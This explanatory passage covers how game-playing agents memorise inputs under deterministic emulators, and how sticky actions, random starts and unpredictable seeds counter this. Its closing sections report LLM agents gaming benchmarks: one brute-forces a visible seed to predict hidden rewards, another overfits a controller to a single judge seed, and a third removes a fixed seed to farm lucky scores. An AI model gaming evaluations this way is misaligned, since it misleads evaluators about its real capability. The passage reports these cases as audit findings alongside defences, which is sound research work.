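In many of the other *Q\*bert* results, the delay at the start had no effect on the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list several networks that got the same score in all 30 test games, including one that scored 12,775 every time. Either these networks handled every start equally well, or waiting before the first move doesn't change *Q\*bert* in a way that affected their play.

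### Newer agents that store their actions

Some recent agents built on language models record and reuse their own actions, mainly to save time and computation. They usually check the screen as they go. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes a phone agent that turns successful sequences of taps into templates. The agent checks that each stored action fits the current situation before reusing it. If the check fails, a model plans new steps for the rest of the task.

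*EchoPath* (2026) uses a similar approach for software with windows and buttons. The agent looks for a stored sequence that fits the task and the application, compares the current screen with the recorded one, and locates each button again before clicking it. If it can't find a button, it first tries to repair that single step. Both agents replay sequences closed-loop, using feedback as they go, so they can still succeed when a button has moved.

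Game benchmarks have also begun to let agents carry information between attempts. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark of Unreal Engine games, the agent plays several games, reviews what happened, and takes a notebook and a set of tested skills into the next round. It still chooses its keyboard and mouse actions from recent images. The documented cases of agents memorising inputs in games remain the Atari programs and, on weaker evidence, Whidden's agent.

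### Testing whether an agent reacts

The simplest test for memorisation is to record an agent's actions, reset the game, and replay them without using the screen. If the benchmark always starts from the same state and has no noise, the replay reproduces every agent's score, as the proof shows, even if the agent reacts perfectly. A successful replay therefore exposes a weakness in the benchmark, because a fixed list of actions can match its scores, but gives no information about the agent.

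To tell whether an agent has memorised its inputs, a tester has to change the game's start and compare the agent, which sees the screen, with a replay of the actions it took from the original start. If the agent scores much higher than the replay across many new starts, it is using what it sees. If both scores collapse, the original score probably came from memorised actions.

Blanking the agent's screen can be a misleading test for memorisation. Many Atari networks receive only the last four frames and have no other memory, so they can't count frames. They can memorise a sequence only by linking particular pictures to particular buttons. With a blank screen, such a network fails just as a skilful player would, even though it was using the screen only to find its place in the sequence.

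This kind of memorising shows up more clearly when a tester loads a recorded game, delays one button press by a frame, and then lets the agent continue on its own. In many games the delay changes every later random draw, so enemies end up in slightly different places. An agent with general skill should still play at about its usual level, but one that has learned which button to press for each exact screen image is likely to play badly, because the images are new to it.

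If an agent chooses an action only every four or five frames, the tester has to insert the extra frame in the emulator, because the agent can't delay a press by less than one of its own steps. A shift in the middle of the game also tests more than a delay at the start, which may have no effect, as the identical *Q\*bert* scores suggest.

A single timing shift isn't enough to test whether an agent has memorised its inputs. In the toy game, moving the kill from frame 12 to 13 or 14 still produces the item, but moving it to 15 does not. If one shift in ten would break a memorised run, 20 shifts at random points would all fail to break it about 12 percent of the time, and 40 would all fail about 1.5 percent of the time.

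The tester should compare the agent's scores in the shifted games with its ordinary average rather than its best score. The best score is partly due to luck, so even an excellent player would do worse after a shift. Some drops in score are also unrelated to memory. For example, a one-frame delay at the edge of the *Q\*bert* pyramid can make a careful player lose a life.

A fixed list of button presses can also pass tests that would break most memorised runs. Set Side B's *Beating Pokemon Platinum Comprehensively* reports that a player named MartSnack found one sequence that completes *Pokémon Platinum* on any of the more than four billion random courses the game can take. The sequence repeatedly brings the different courses back into step. A player following it doesn't need to look at the screen or start from a particular seed. Changing the seed would expose the Brute at once but wouldn't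 affect this list, although a delayed press might.

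## What adding noise to a training environment prevents and what it does not

A tester who suspects that an agent has memorised its inputs can delay one press and see whether the score drops sharply. Researchers can also build such disturbances into the environment, so that each game differs a little from the last. This variation defeats programs that replay a list of inputs, such as the Brute. It does much less against an agent that watches the screen and exploits something that doesn't depend on exact timing.

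The designers of Atari games didn't intend every playthrough to be identical. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that programmers had to write a fixed seed for the random number generator into the cartridge. The generator was usually a linear feedback shift register, which shifts its bits by one place and computes a new bit from some of the old ones. The program advanced it once per frame, even on the title screen, and because people take varying amounts of time to start playing, its state was practically random by the time they did. Other games used the player's actions as a source of randomness. A learning agent can begin on the same frame every time and repeat the same actions, which removes the variation that the designers relied on.

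### Five ways to add noise

Researchers have reintroduced variation in several ways. The table draws on comparisons by Machado and colleagues and in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021). A no-op means pressing no buttons.

| Method | What it disturbs | What stays deterministic | Cost to a player who reacts to the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The emulator waits a random number of frames, often 0 to 30, before the agent takes over | Everything after the start | None to control, but the starting position may be unfamiliar |
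| Human starts | The game begins at a random point from a recording of human play | Everything after the start | Scores from different starting points aren't comparable |
| Random action replacement | With a small probability, a random action replaces the chosen one | The game's response to the actions it receives | One wrong action can be fatal |
| Random frame skip | Each action lasts a random number of frames, for example 3, 4 or 5 | Which action happens, and that it begins at once | The player can't react until the action ends |
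| Sticky actions | A new action sometimes begins late, because the emulator repeats the old one | Any stretch in which the player keeps the same action | Some presses come a frame or more late |

No-op starts imitate a person's delay at the title screen, but their effect varies between games. According to Machado and colleagues, no-op starts change nothing in *Freeway*. Human starts place the agent in more varied situations, but someone has to choose those situations, and the choice affects the scores. For example, a player can score 21 points in a full game of *Pong* but not from a position late in the game.

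The other three methods act throughout the game. Random replacement is the most disruptive. In *Q\*bert*, for example, a single wrong jump at the edge of the pyramid loses a life. With sticky actions, the player can choose a no-op shortly before landing next to the edge, and the old jump command will probably have stopped by the time the character lands. Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay that the player can't cancel, under which the character may keep jumping.

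Random frame skip makes a memorised list of actions drift from its original schedule, while sticky actions do not. If each action lasts 3, 4 or 5 frames with equal probability, the list is typically about 8 frames ahead or behind after 100 actions, so an event that depends on the frame count will probably turn out differently. With sticky actions, a late press doesn't delay the next one, which is still sent on its planned frame.

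Noise can also come from real communication delays, as in *StarCraft* or on robots. Machado and colleagues point out that researchers can't reproduce such noise on other hardware, and that it disappears if the connection is fast enough.

### How long a sticky action lasts

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions, which they built into a new version of the ALE. With probability 0.25 on every frame, the emulator repeats the action it carried out on the previous frame. Otherwise, it carries out the agent's chosen action.

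Suppose an agent has been moving left and now chooses right, and keeps choosing right. For the change to come exactly *k* frames late, the emulator has to repeat the old action *k* times in a row and then accept the new one. The probability is

*P*(*k*) = 0.25ᵏ × 0.75

| Delay | On time | 1 frame | 2 frames | 3 frames | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 75% | 18.75% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

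Machado and colleagues print the formula with its factors swapped, as 0.75ᵏ × 0.25. This contradicts their own definition, because only 25 percent of changes would then happen on time and the average delay would be three frames.

The correct average delay, *D*, is much shorter. With probability 0.25, the agent loses one frame and then faces the same chance of another delay, so *D* = 0.25 × (1 + *D*). This gives *D* = 1/3 of a frame, or about 5.6 milliseconds.

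Most agents choose an action only every four or five frames, but the emulator decides at random on every frame whether to repeat the old action. When an agent chooses every four frames, its new action has no effect only if the emulator repeats the old one on all four, which happens once in 256 choices. An agent that chooses on every frame loses a single-frame button press one time in four, because it has already released the button by the next frame.

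With sticky actions, a list of inputs that needs all *n* changes of action to happen on the exact frame works with probability 0.75ⁿ. A list with five changes works 24 percent of the time, one with ten works 5.6 percent of the time, and one with twenty works about once in 315 games. Only changes count, so a list that holds Up for a whole game of *Freeway* plays out the same with or without sticky actions. These figures also assume that the agent can't predict the noise, but it could if the emulator drew the noise from the same known seed in every game.

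### What happened to programs that memorise

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, DQN and a third program with and without sticky actions. The third program learns by a method called Sarsa and uses hand-designed features of the picture instead of a neural network. As before, each program played 50 million frames.

| Game | The Brute, without → with noise | DQN, without → with noise | Sarsa, without → with noise |
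|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

The Brute lost between 62 and 96 percent of its score in the four games where it had been scoring more than a point or two. DQN lost 11 percent in *Asterix* and stayed within 3 percent of its old score in the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that the noise substantially affects only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on the Sarsa program, which lost 10 to 19 percent in four of the five games, but the Brute's losses were still far larger.

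The Brute's tree stores pictures as well as actions, so in principle it could learn a different continuation for each effect of the noise, but in practice there are too many. Even if each change of action had only two possible outcomes, ten changes would lead to 1,024 different histories, and the program would have to explore each one separately. Its 50 million frames amount to only about 2,800 five-minute games.

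Hausknecht and Stone had already compared types of noise using two agents, each a set of neural networks produced by an evolutionary method. The memorising agent had evolved on fully deterministic games. The other had evolved on the same games with a 0.5 percent chance of a random action at each step, which made it weaker in a deterministic game but more tolerant of noise. Ideal noise would lower the first agent's scores without affecting the second's. They tested each type of noise in one run through 61 games.

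No-op starts of 0 to 499 frames changed the memorising agent's score in every game except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero both times. They also badly hurt the noise-trained agent, perhaps because waiting up to eight seconds can leave the player in a poor position. Random actions ruined the memorising agent's scores even at a rate of 0.5 percent, which at one decision per frame is about one random action every three seconds. Randomly repeating the last action hurt that agent just as much but had very little effect on the noise-trained agent, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred this method, which is essentially the same idea as sticky actions.

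Part of the memorising agent's fall is probably lost luck, which noise would take even from an agent that plays by watching the screen.

Google researchers Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) later repeated the comparison with stronger agents in *Dopamine*, which describes software for training agents. They tested DQN and Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both, though Rainbow seemed to do better with them in *Space Invaders*. Rainbow outperformed DQN with or without sticky actions.

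In another, less reassuring comparison by Castro and colleagues, the agent C51 was far ahead in *Seaquest* under the settings from the original publications, but the agent IQN led under Dopamine's standard settings. Those settings include sticky actions, but they also change when a game counts as over and how often agents act at random, so the sticky actions may not be why the ranking changed.

Dopamine turns sticky actions on by default. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues noted that many recent publications still used no-op starts, and they tested Go-Explore's final network with both kinds of noise at once. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues described 200 million frames of training with a repeat probability of 0.25 as the common procedure. Some researchers still use deterministic games. Li and colleagues searched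 a deterministic *Frogger* the same year. Citing the Brute's results, they expected their method to do much worse under noise, but they didn't test this.

### The cost to precise play

Hausknecht and Stone argue that any forced randomness from outside the game necessarily makes a learning agent play worse. Someone measuring how well a machine can play might therefore object that sticky actions penalise legitimate precision as well as memorisation. Under sticky actions, a dodge that works on only one frame succeeds 75 percent of the time, however well the agent understands the game, so an agent that needed thirty such dodges would get through about once in 5,600 games.

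Ecoffet and colleagues reply that Atari games were made for people, so scores comparable to a human's should still be possible. The model of human timing used earlier for the Nidoran manipulation supports this. In that model, a player whose presses scatter by 12 milliseconds hits a single frame only 51 percent of the time and would hit thirty in a row about twice in a billion attempts, so a game that required this would have been unplayable. Giacobbe and Kroening describe sticky actions as an imitation of a person's imperfect timing.

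This reply works if the aim is to compare agents with people, but not if it is to find the highest score a machine could reach, because some of that score may come from precision that no person has. A lower score under noise is also hard to interpret, since it can mean that the agent had memorised a sequence or that its skilful play needed exact timing. Hausknecht and Stone suggest avoiding the problem with two-player games, where an opponent's choices vary from game to game and the agent keeps full control of its own actions.

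### Starting positions that an agent can learn one by one

No-op starts leave the agent's control intact but produce very few different games. A wait of 0 to 30 frames, as in the *Q\*bert* tests, allows at most 31 different games if the agent always picks the action it rates highest.

Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games, such as not losing a life or not overheating the gun in *Assault*, and checked seven trained agents against them. Because they used 30 starts, they could play every possible game and know for certain whether an agent ever broke a rule. The agent kept the rule in all 30 games in only 72 of the 301 agent-rule pairs. In most of the others, it broke the rule in every game.

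A training run of 200 million frames contains about 11,000 five-minute games, so each of the 31 starts would come up about 360 times. An agent could learn a separate sequence for each start, provided that the opening pictures show which one it has. In line with this, Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well with no-op starts and with human starts. They add that exploits that need perfect timing, like the one in *Q\*bert*, remain possible.

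A longer wait gives more possible starts, but it has the drawback that Hausknecht and Stone observed. Sticky actions instead add a new random choice on every frame, so an agent can't try the possibilities one at a time.

### Exploits with wide windows

Sticky actions can only delay a press, so the best way to hit an input window is to aim for its first frame. The press then misses a window of *w* frames only if the emulator repeats the old action on all *w* frames, which has a probability of 0.25ʷ.

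| Input window | One press | 10 presses in a row | 100 presses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 75% | 5.6% | practically never |
| 2 frames | 94% | 52% | 0.2% |
| 3 frames | 98% | 85% | 21% |
| 4 frames | 99.6% | 96% | 68% |
| 5 frames | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

In the toy game with a seed of 0, the item drops if the player kills the enemy on frame 3, 12, 13 or 14. With the added noise, an agent that has memorised frame 3 gets the item 75 percent of the time. One that has memorised frame 12 gets it more than 98 percent of the time, because a delay of one or two frames also succeeds. If training rewards the average score, noise favours the wider window. Real-time runners choose sequences with wide windows for the same reason.

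Some of their techniques would work almost unchanged under sticky actions. In the Nidoran manipulation in *Pokémon Red*, a buffered input still works if the press is slightly late, and holding the direction button while walking leaves no change of action for the emulator to delay. An agent that aimed for the first frame of the four-frame window for closing the battle message would miss the window once in 256 attempts on average.

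An agent that releases the button after every step, as Pleines and colleagues' agents did, would be more vulnerable. A quarter of its steps would begin late, usually putting the generator in a different state from then on. Pleines and colleagues suggested random presses after each reset, which would change the start but leave the rest of the game deterministic.

### Trying again after a miss

Unlike a fixed list, an agent that watches the screen can try again after a failure. Suppose a boss is vulnerable on a single frame, that the agent can see this moment coming, and that the same chance returns a few seconds later. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75. The emulator makes a new random choice each time, so the attempts are independent, and the chance of at least one success in three is

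1 − 0.25³ = 98.4%

If a run contains ten such bosses, the agent has an 85 percent chance of beating every boss within three attempts. A list that allows one attempt per boss has a 5.6 percent chance of beating all ten.

Even a long sequence of exact presses becomes practical if the agent can retry it freely. A sequence with ten exact changes takes about 18 attempts on average, or 36 seconds if each attempt lasts two seconds. Retries help much less if failure is heavily penalized. If each mistake in *Q\*bert* lost the agent one of three lives, it would succeed in about 16 percent of games.

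The size of the reward also matters. The *Q\*bert* bug was worth nearly a million points. The timing precision it requires isn't known, but suppose it needed ten exactly timed input changes and the agent had one attempt per game. With noise, the bug would work in 5.6 percent of games and still add about 56,000 points per game on average. Another network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained scored 12,775 in every test game. Noise would make the bug rarer, but training for the highest average score would still favour an agent that tries it.

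### Memorising levels despite the noise

Sticky actions and random starts may also fail to reveal an agent that has memorised the right choices rather than the timing of button presses. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested this with small grid mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Overfitting means doing well on the training examples but not on new ones.

In each maze, the agent had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. A level number seeded each maze, so Zhang and colleagues could train on one set of levels and test on another. The highest possible reward per maze was 2.1.

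They also randomized the rewards in some of the training mazes. Each object's reward had a 50 percent chance of changing sign, so a normally good object could be harmful. The signs stayed the same for a given level. An agent could do well only by memorizing the objects in each maze, which would not help it in a new one. The table gives average rewards for the three best agents with a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture.

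| Training levels | Normal rewards: training levels | Normal rewards: new levels | Random rewards: training levels | Random rewards: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups of agents performed perfectly on the training levels, but those trained on only ten levels performed very poorly on new ones. With random rewards, the agents memorised a thousand mazes almost perfectly.

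Zhang and colleagues then added noise during training by starting agents at random positions in the maze, repeating the previous action with probability 0.25 (sticky actions), or both. The agents did slightly better on new levels, but they still learned the random rewards almost perfectly.

Next, Zhang and colleagues trained agents without noise and added it only when testing them on the training levels, as someone checking for memorisation might do. The overfitted agents kept their high scores. Whether the actions were more or less sticky, the test barely distinguished agents trained on 10 levels from those trained on 10,000, although the two groups performed very differently on new levels.

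This happens because a repeated action usually moves the agent only one square off its path. The maze looks almost the same from there, so a network that has learned which objects are good in this maze can still collect them, even if some of its actions are wrong. But the Brute depends on an exact history, so noise does reveal it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment shows that a good score under sticky actions isn't proof of general skill, but it doesn't show that Atari agents have memorised their games to the same extent. Mazes are easy to memorise even with sticky actions, because nothing in them requires exact timing. In an Atari game, a late step can put the player in front of a car and may change any random draws after it. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents on separate levels even in noisy environments.

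### Shortcuts that don't depend on timing

Atari games have few separate levels to hold back for a test, so Blüml and colleagues created variations of the games by changing values in their memory. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games, most of them meant to be easier than the original. For example, the cars stand still in one variation of *Freeway*, and one variation of *Kangaroo* has no monkeys or falling coconuts.

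Agents trained with sticky actions on 17 games, using several learning methods, all did clearly worse overall on about 30 variations of those games. In a closer comparison of 15 games with one variation each, agents trained with IMPALA, the standard method that held up best, lost more than half their performance in 10 games. The other standard methods lost even more.

About 130 people played the same 15 pairs of games. Each practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. They did better on the variation in 13 pairs, slightly worse in *Bank Heist* and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variation has a different maze. Harder games therefore can't explain the drops in the agents' scores, at least in most cases.

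In *Pong*, agents can learn a shortcut that survives the noise. The computer-controlled paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position almost always indicates the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. In the HackAtari variation, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent, which makes the game no harder for a person but removes that clue. Sticky actions don't expose this reliance on the opponent's paddle, because they delay the agent's own movements and leave the link between the ball and the opponent intact.

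The other variations are harder to interpret. A network that has never seen a motionless car may play badly because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it wasn't relying on a shortcut. Either way, training with sticky actions didn't prepare the agents for the change.

Blüml and colleagues recommend testing agents on variations not used in training, but acknowledge that agents may start to overfit to HackAtari's variations too if it becomes popular.

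## Making seeds and generators hard to predict

Sticky actions disturb an agent's timing but leave the game's random numbers just as predictable. A designer can also make the numbers themselves harder to predict by choosing a seed nobody can guess, using a generator whose state nobody can work out from its output, or mixing new unpredictable data (entropy) into the state during play.

### Three ways to protect the numbers

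An unguessable seed has to come from something the player neither knows nor controls, and it needs enough possible values. If there are too few, players can identify even a truly random seed from what the game shows, as the *NetHack* group did with 4.3 billion possible seeds.

Each extra bit in the seed doubles the number of seeds to search, but this doesn't help if there is a quicker way to find the state. Xoroshiro128+, a generator in *Pokémon Sword* and *Shield*, has a 128-bit state. It updates that state only by moving bits and combining them with exclusive or, and the last bit of each output is the exclusive or of two bits of the state. A coin flip that depends only on that last bit therefore gives the player an equation relating bits of the starting state.

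With three unknown digits *a*, *b* and *c*, for example, a player might learn from the flips that *a* and *b* differ, that *b* and *c* are equal, and that *c* is 1, so *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. With 128 unknown digits, the player needs 128 independent equations, which a computer can solve almost at once.

A cryptographically secure generator has no known shortcut of this kind. Even someone who has seen all its earlier output can't, with any feasible amount of computing, predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. As Glitch City Wiki's *Luck manipulation* points out, enough results still identify any finite seed in principle. But the player would have to find it by trying seeds one by one, and a 128-bit seed has far too many possible values to try.

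Fresh entropy limits the damage if someone finds the state anyway, such as by reading the memory. Lecture slides from UC San Diego list prediction resistance as a separate requirement, meaning that someone who learns the state at one moment should be unable to tell the next output from random numbers. A fixed procedure can't achieve this alone, because anyone who has the state can carry out the same steps. GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections, therefore reseeds one of its generators after a fixed number of bytes.

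The game must also add new data in large batches. Suppose a game mixes one random binary digit into its state after every ten coin flips. The digit doubles the player's list of candidate states, but the next ten flips cut the list by a factor of about 1,000, so the player can keep up. If the game instead saves 64 random digits and mixes them in together, the player faces 18 billion billion possibilities.

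Adding fresh entropy during play makes some features harder to build. *Emerald* can replay a recorded battle because it stores the generator's state at the start. If the game added entropy during the battle, it would have to store that too.

### Pokémon after the clock-seeded games

*Pokémon Black* and *White* and their sequels, the next games for the Nintendo DS, still use an LCG, but with a state of 64 binary digits. A post in *How to determine the formula for a random number generator?* gives the formula for *Black 2*:

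*X*ₙ₊₁ = (6,726,279,311,198,226,789 · *X*ₙ + 2,531,011) mod 2⁶⁴

At one advance per frame, this sequence would take nearly 10 billion years to repeat, compared with 828 days for *Emerald*'s.

According to Bulbapedia, these games make their seed from the date, the time, the buttons held and other data, moments before the Nintendo logo appears. They run the data through a hash function, which scrambles it so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work back from the result. In *Black*, a program therefore has to try dates and times until one gives a suitable seed, whereas in *Diamond* a player can start from the wanted seed and solve for a date and time.

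The program can easily find a second whose seed gives the desired IVs. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, and about one seed in 1.07 billion gives a particular set of IVs at a given position in the sequence. Trying every second should therefore turn up about three suitable ones, and each combination of held buttons provides another 3.2 billion seeds to try.

Players of *Black* and *White* can set the console's clock, as in *Diamond*. *The BW RNG Manipulation Guide*, by Kaphotics, calls this an obvious flaw. The UC San Diego slides describe the general problem that an attacker may control some of the data that go into a seed. They recommend combining several sources and hoping that the attacker doesn't control all of them. Because manipulation works in *Black* and *White*, the data that players can't control must be constant or take only a few values on a given console.

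Later games added a cryptographically secure generator. Bulbapedia reports that *Sword* and *Shield* (2019) use one to choose the initial seed and to create legendary Pokémon that don't walk around the map, and that players can't manipulate it. But these games use Xoroshiro128+ to create the Pokémon that do walk around, and players discovered in October 2021 that they could manipulate those. The game computes each one's PID and IVs from a 32-bit seed, so there are at most 4.3 billion possible results, however large the generator's state.

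| Games | Generator | Reported manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| *Black*, *White* and sequels | LCG with 64 binary digits, Mersenne Twister for IVs | Works |
| *X*, *Y*, *Omega Ruby*, *Alpha Sapphire* | LCG with 64 binary digits, according to Bulbapedia | Requires external tools, according to Glitch City Wiki |
| *Sword*, *Shield* | Xoroshiro128+ and a cryptographically secure generator | Works for some Pokémon |
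| *Scarlet*, *Violet* | Not publicly known | Virtually impossible, according to Scientific American |

Sources disagree about which games resist manipulation. Glitch City Wiki states that, except for the four sixth-generation games, *X* to *Alpha Sapphire*, players can predict and control all the Pokémon games without external tools. But its list of guides ends with the seventh generation, so the statement may not cover *Sword* or *Scarlet*. According to Bulbapedia, the sixth generation uses the same main generator as *Black* and *White*. If both sources are right, the sixth generation is probably harder to manipulate because of its seed.

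Scientific American reports that traditional manipulation is virtually impossible in *Scarlet* and *Violet* (2022), and that the developers' exact method remains unclear. A Reddit user guessed that the seed comes from the console's hardware random number generator. ferlo95 (2024), who had spent almost a year manipulating nearly every Pokémon game, also considered manipulation impossible in these two. The evidence that it is impossible is that experienced players have found no method, which is weaker than evidence of how the generator works.

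### One seed for every online battle

When *Scarlet* and *Violet* came out, some random outcomes in their online Battle Stadium were highly predictable. A player reported on Reddit that Frost Breath, an attack that normally hits 90 percent of the time, always missed there if it was the first move of the battle to need an accuracy check. According to Nintendo Life (2022), the player tested this 14 times and it missed every time. The probability of 14 such misses in a row by chance is 1 in 100 trillion. Automaton's *Pokémon Scarlet and Violet seem to use the same RNG seed* reports that the outlet's own tests confirmed a fixed seed in the stadium's Casual Battles.

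Pokécharms explains that both consoles in an online battle have to compute the same random outcomes, so they need to share a seed. The mistake was giving every pair of players the same seed.

TheGamer describes how players could use this to land Sheer Cold, a move that knocks out the opponent in one hit but usually misses. One method, which required no timed input, was to use Fake Out and then Sheer Cold, provided that the opponent didn't move before the player. Fake Out probably used up values until a favourable one was next, much as killing the right enemies does in *Hagane*.

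### Repeatable noise

The noise in a training environment also comes from a generator, so it is the same in every game if the generator always starts from the same seed.

Suppose the toy generator supplies the noise for sticky actions, and the environment repeats the previous action whenever the state is below 4. This happens on 4 of the 16 states, which matches the 25 percent repeat rate in the ALE. With a seed of 0, the environment repeats the action only on frames 0, 1, 2 and 7 before frame 16. A new press therefore always takes effect a frame late if it is meant for frame 7 and on time if it is meant for frame 12.

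A list of inputs with ten exactly timed changes would work 5.6 percent of the time against unpredictable noise. Against this predictable noise, the list works either always or never, so a program like the Brute can search for one that always works.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE, turns sticky actions on by default. According to its *Environment Specifications*, the developers chose a probability of 0.25 because it was the highest at which human testers noticed no delay. But they also want researchers to be able to repeat an experiment exactly. According to the foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, version 0.7.0 (2021) corrected a flaw in how the noise generator starts, which the developers called one of the last barriers to a fully deterministic ALE.

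Since version 0.7.4 (2022), researchers can pass a seed when they reset a game. The example in Farama Foundation's *Atari Environments* passes 42. If a researcher passes the seed only before the first game, the generator normally continues from its current state and later games get different noise. If the researcher passes 42 at every reset, every game gets the same noise. An older Farama wrapper, shown in Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, derives two seeds from the seed it receives, one for random frame skips and one for the ALE's own generator. Anyone who knows the original seed can compute both kinds of noise.

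Seeding can also go wrong by accident. Version 0.11.0 (2025) introduced a way to run many Atari games at once, but it didn't seed them correctly when the seed was 0. The developers fixed this a month later.

The ALE also lets a program choose whether a savestate includes the noise generator's state. If the state is included, the same noise follows every reload, and the program can search for inputs that work well with that noise, as a TAS maker would. Otherwise, the noise can differ after each reload.

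### Finding the seed by computation

An Atari network that only maps pictures to button presses can't calculate the next noise value from a seed, but a visible seed can be enough for an agent built on a language model to do so, because it can write and run programs.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks, looking for cases in which an agent scored well without the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. They also constructed test cases, one of which used a bandit task. In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to balance trying new options against using the best one found so far.

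The program that ran the task took its generator's seed from a visible command-line parameter. One agent wrote the seed 42 into its solution. Another tried about 200,000 seeds and accepted one only if the first-round numbers it produced matched those the agent had received to within 10⁻¹². With the right seed, the agent could compute the hidden rewards and choose the best option in every round. The score rose from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0.

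This is prediction by computation, without input timing. The agent did what the *NetHack* group did with the Tourist's equipment, but with a much smaller list of seeds and more precise observations. A single number between 0 and 1, known to within 10⁻¹², gives about 39 bits of information, and telling 200,000 seeds apart takes only 17.6.

Shao and colleagues built the case to test their audit method, so it doesn't show how often agents do this without prompting. They found misleading scores in 352 records, of which only 7 involved regularities in how a benchmark generated its tasks and 303 involved publicly available answers. But they rate seed searches as the hardest kind of shortcut to detect. The submitted program looks like a good bandit strategy and opens no private files, but it creates a random number generator at least 200,000 times, which reveals the search.

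They recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source that the agent can't enumerate. The number of possible seeds matters as much as the source. The table is based on an agent testing 200,000 seeds per second, an illustrative speed that Shao and colleagues did not measure.

| Seed | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 201 to 300 | 100 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
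| Any number of up to eight digits | 100 million | 8 minutes |
| 32 binary digits | 4.3 billion | 6 hours |
| 64 binary digits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 million years |

The first two rows correspond to ordinary research practice. *TANDEM* (2026) describes a training method for groups of agents that uses seeds 201 to 300 for final tests and separate seeds for training, so the agents can't memorise the test worlds. The small seed numbers are not a problem here because the agents are trained networks that don't run their own programs, but a coding agent could try all 100 test seeds at once.

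Even an unguessable seed doesn't hide a pattern that holds for every seed. In another constructed case, an agent had to work out which variables cause which others. The benchmark always listed causes before their effects, and the agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by relying on this order. Shuffling the variables would remove the shortcut.

### Reusing a hidden seed

Agents can also exploit a seed they never see if the evaluator keeps using it. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, gives agents at least 12 hours per task and lets them repeatedly submit solutions to a separate judge program, which returns a score. In one task, the agent must train a controller for a simulated two-legged walker.

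During development, the judge tested each controller on a single game with the same seed. One controller scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other games. The agent had fitted the controller to one course, as the Brute fits a list of inputs to one game, and the judge's scores gave it enough information to do so. The developers switched to several hidden seeds. They describe these cases as findings from building the benchmark, not official results, and revised or excluded the affected tasks.

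Fresh randomness caused a different problem in a *NetHack* task. An agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variation would raise its chance of a lucky result. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Scoring an agent by its best submission rewards luck, as does keeping the best of many memorised sequences.

If the judge averages 100 independently seeded games for each submission, the spread in scores that luck causes among equally good submissions is only a tenth as wide as in a single game, so the best of 311 stands out much less.

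### The cost to reproducibility

Secret seeds make it harder for other researchers to check a result. The programs in *Tev* (2026) use no language model to generate test environments for agents. Anyone with the generator, the seed and the size setting can rebuild exactly the same environment. Without the seed, they can only produce other environments of the same kind.

Publishing seeds doesn't make everything repeatable, however. *Habitats* (2026) presents a method in which a language model writes reward rules for agents. Its experiments used three published seeds, but the requests to the language model had no fixed seed, so a repeated run may differ. *ERRAND* (2026), on agents' memory, describes the same limit. It records each run's seed and settings, which lets others reproduce the environment and the spread of results, but not the result of each run, because the servers that run the model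 don't behave identically each time.

Researchers can also depend on a seed without knowing it. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examines ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its program puts the names of the agent's tools into a Python set, which has no fixed order, and then turns the set into a list. The order of that list depends on a hash seed that Python normally picks at random when a program starts. The verdict differed in 1,313 of 20,770 comparisons of the same test case under two hash seeds, but in none of the 5,439 comparisons where the tools were in the same order.

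### Releasing the seeds after the evaluation

One compromise is to draw secret seeds, record them, and publish them only after the evaluation. This keeps agents from preparing for the test games and lets anyone rebuild the games later. It works only under several conditions.

There must be too many possible seeds to search, or an agent can find the chosen ones before their release, as in the bandit task. The seeds must also stay outside the agent's reach while it works. *EdgeBench* keeps its hidden tests in a separate container, an isolated software environment that the agent can't open. If agents receive scores along the way, the evaluator should use different seeds for the final result. Otherwise an agent can fit its solution to the final test without learning the seeds.

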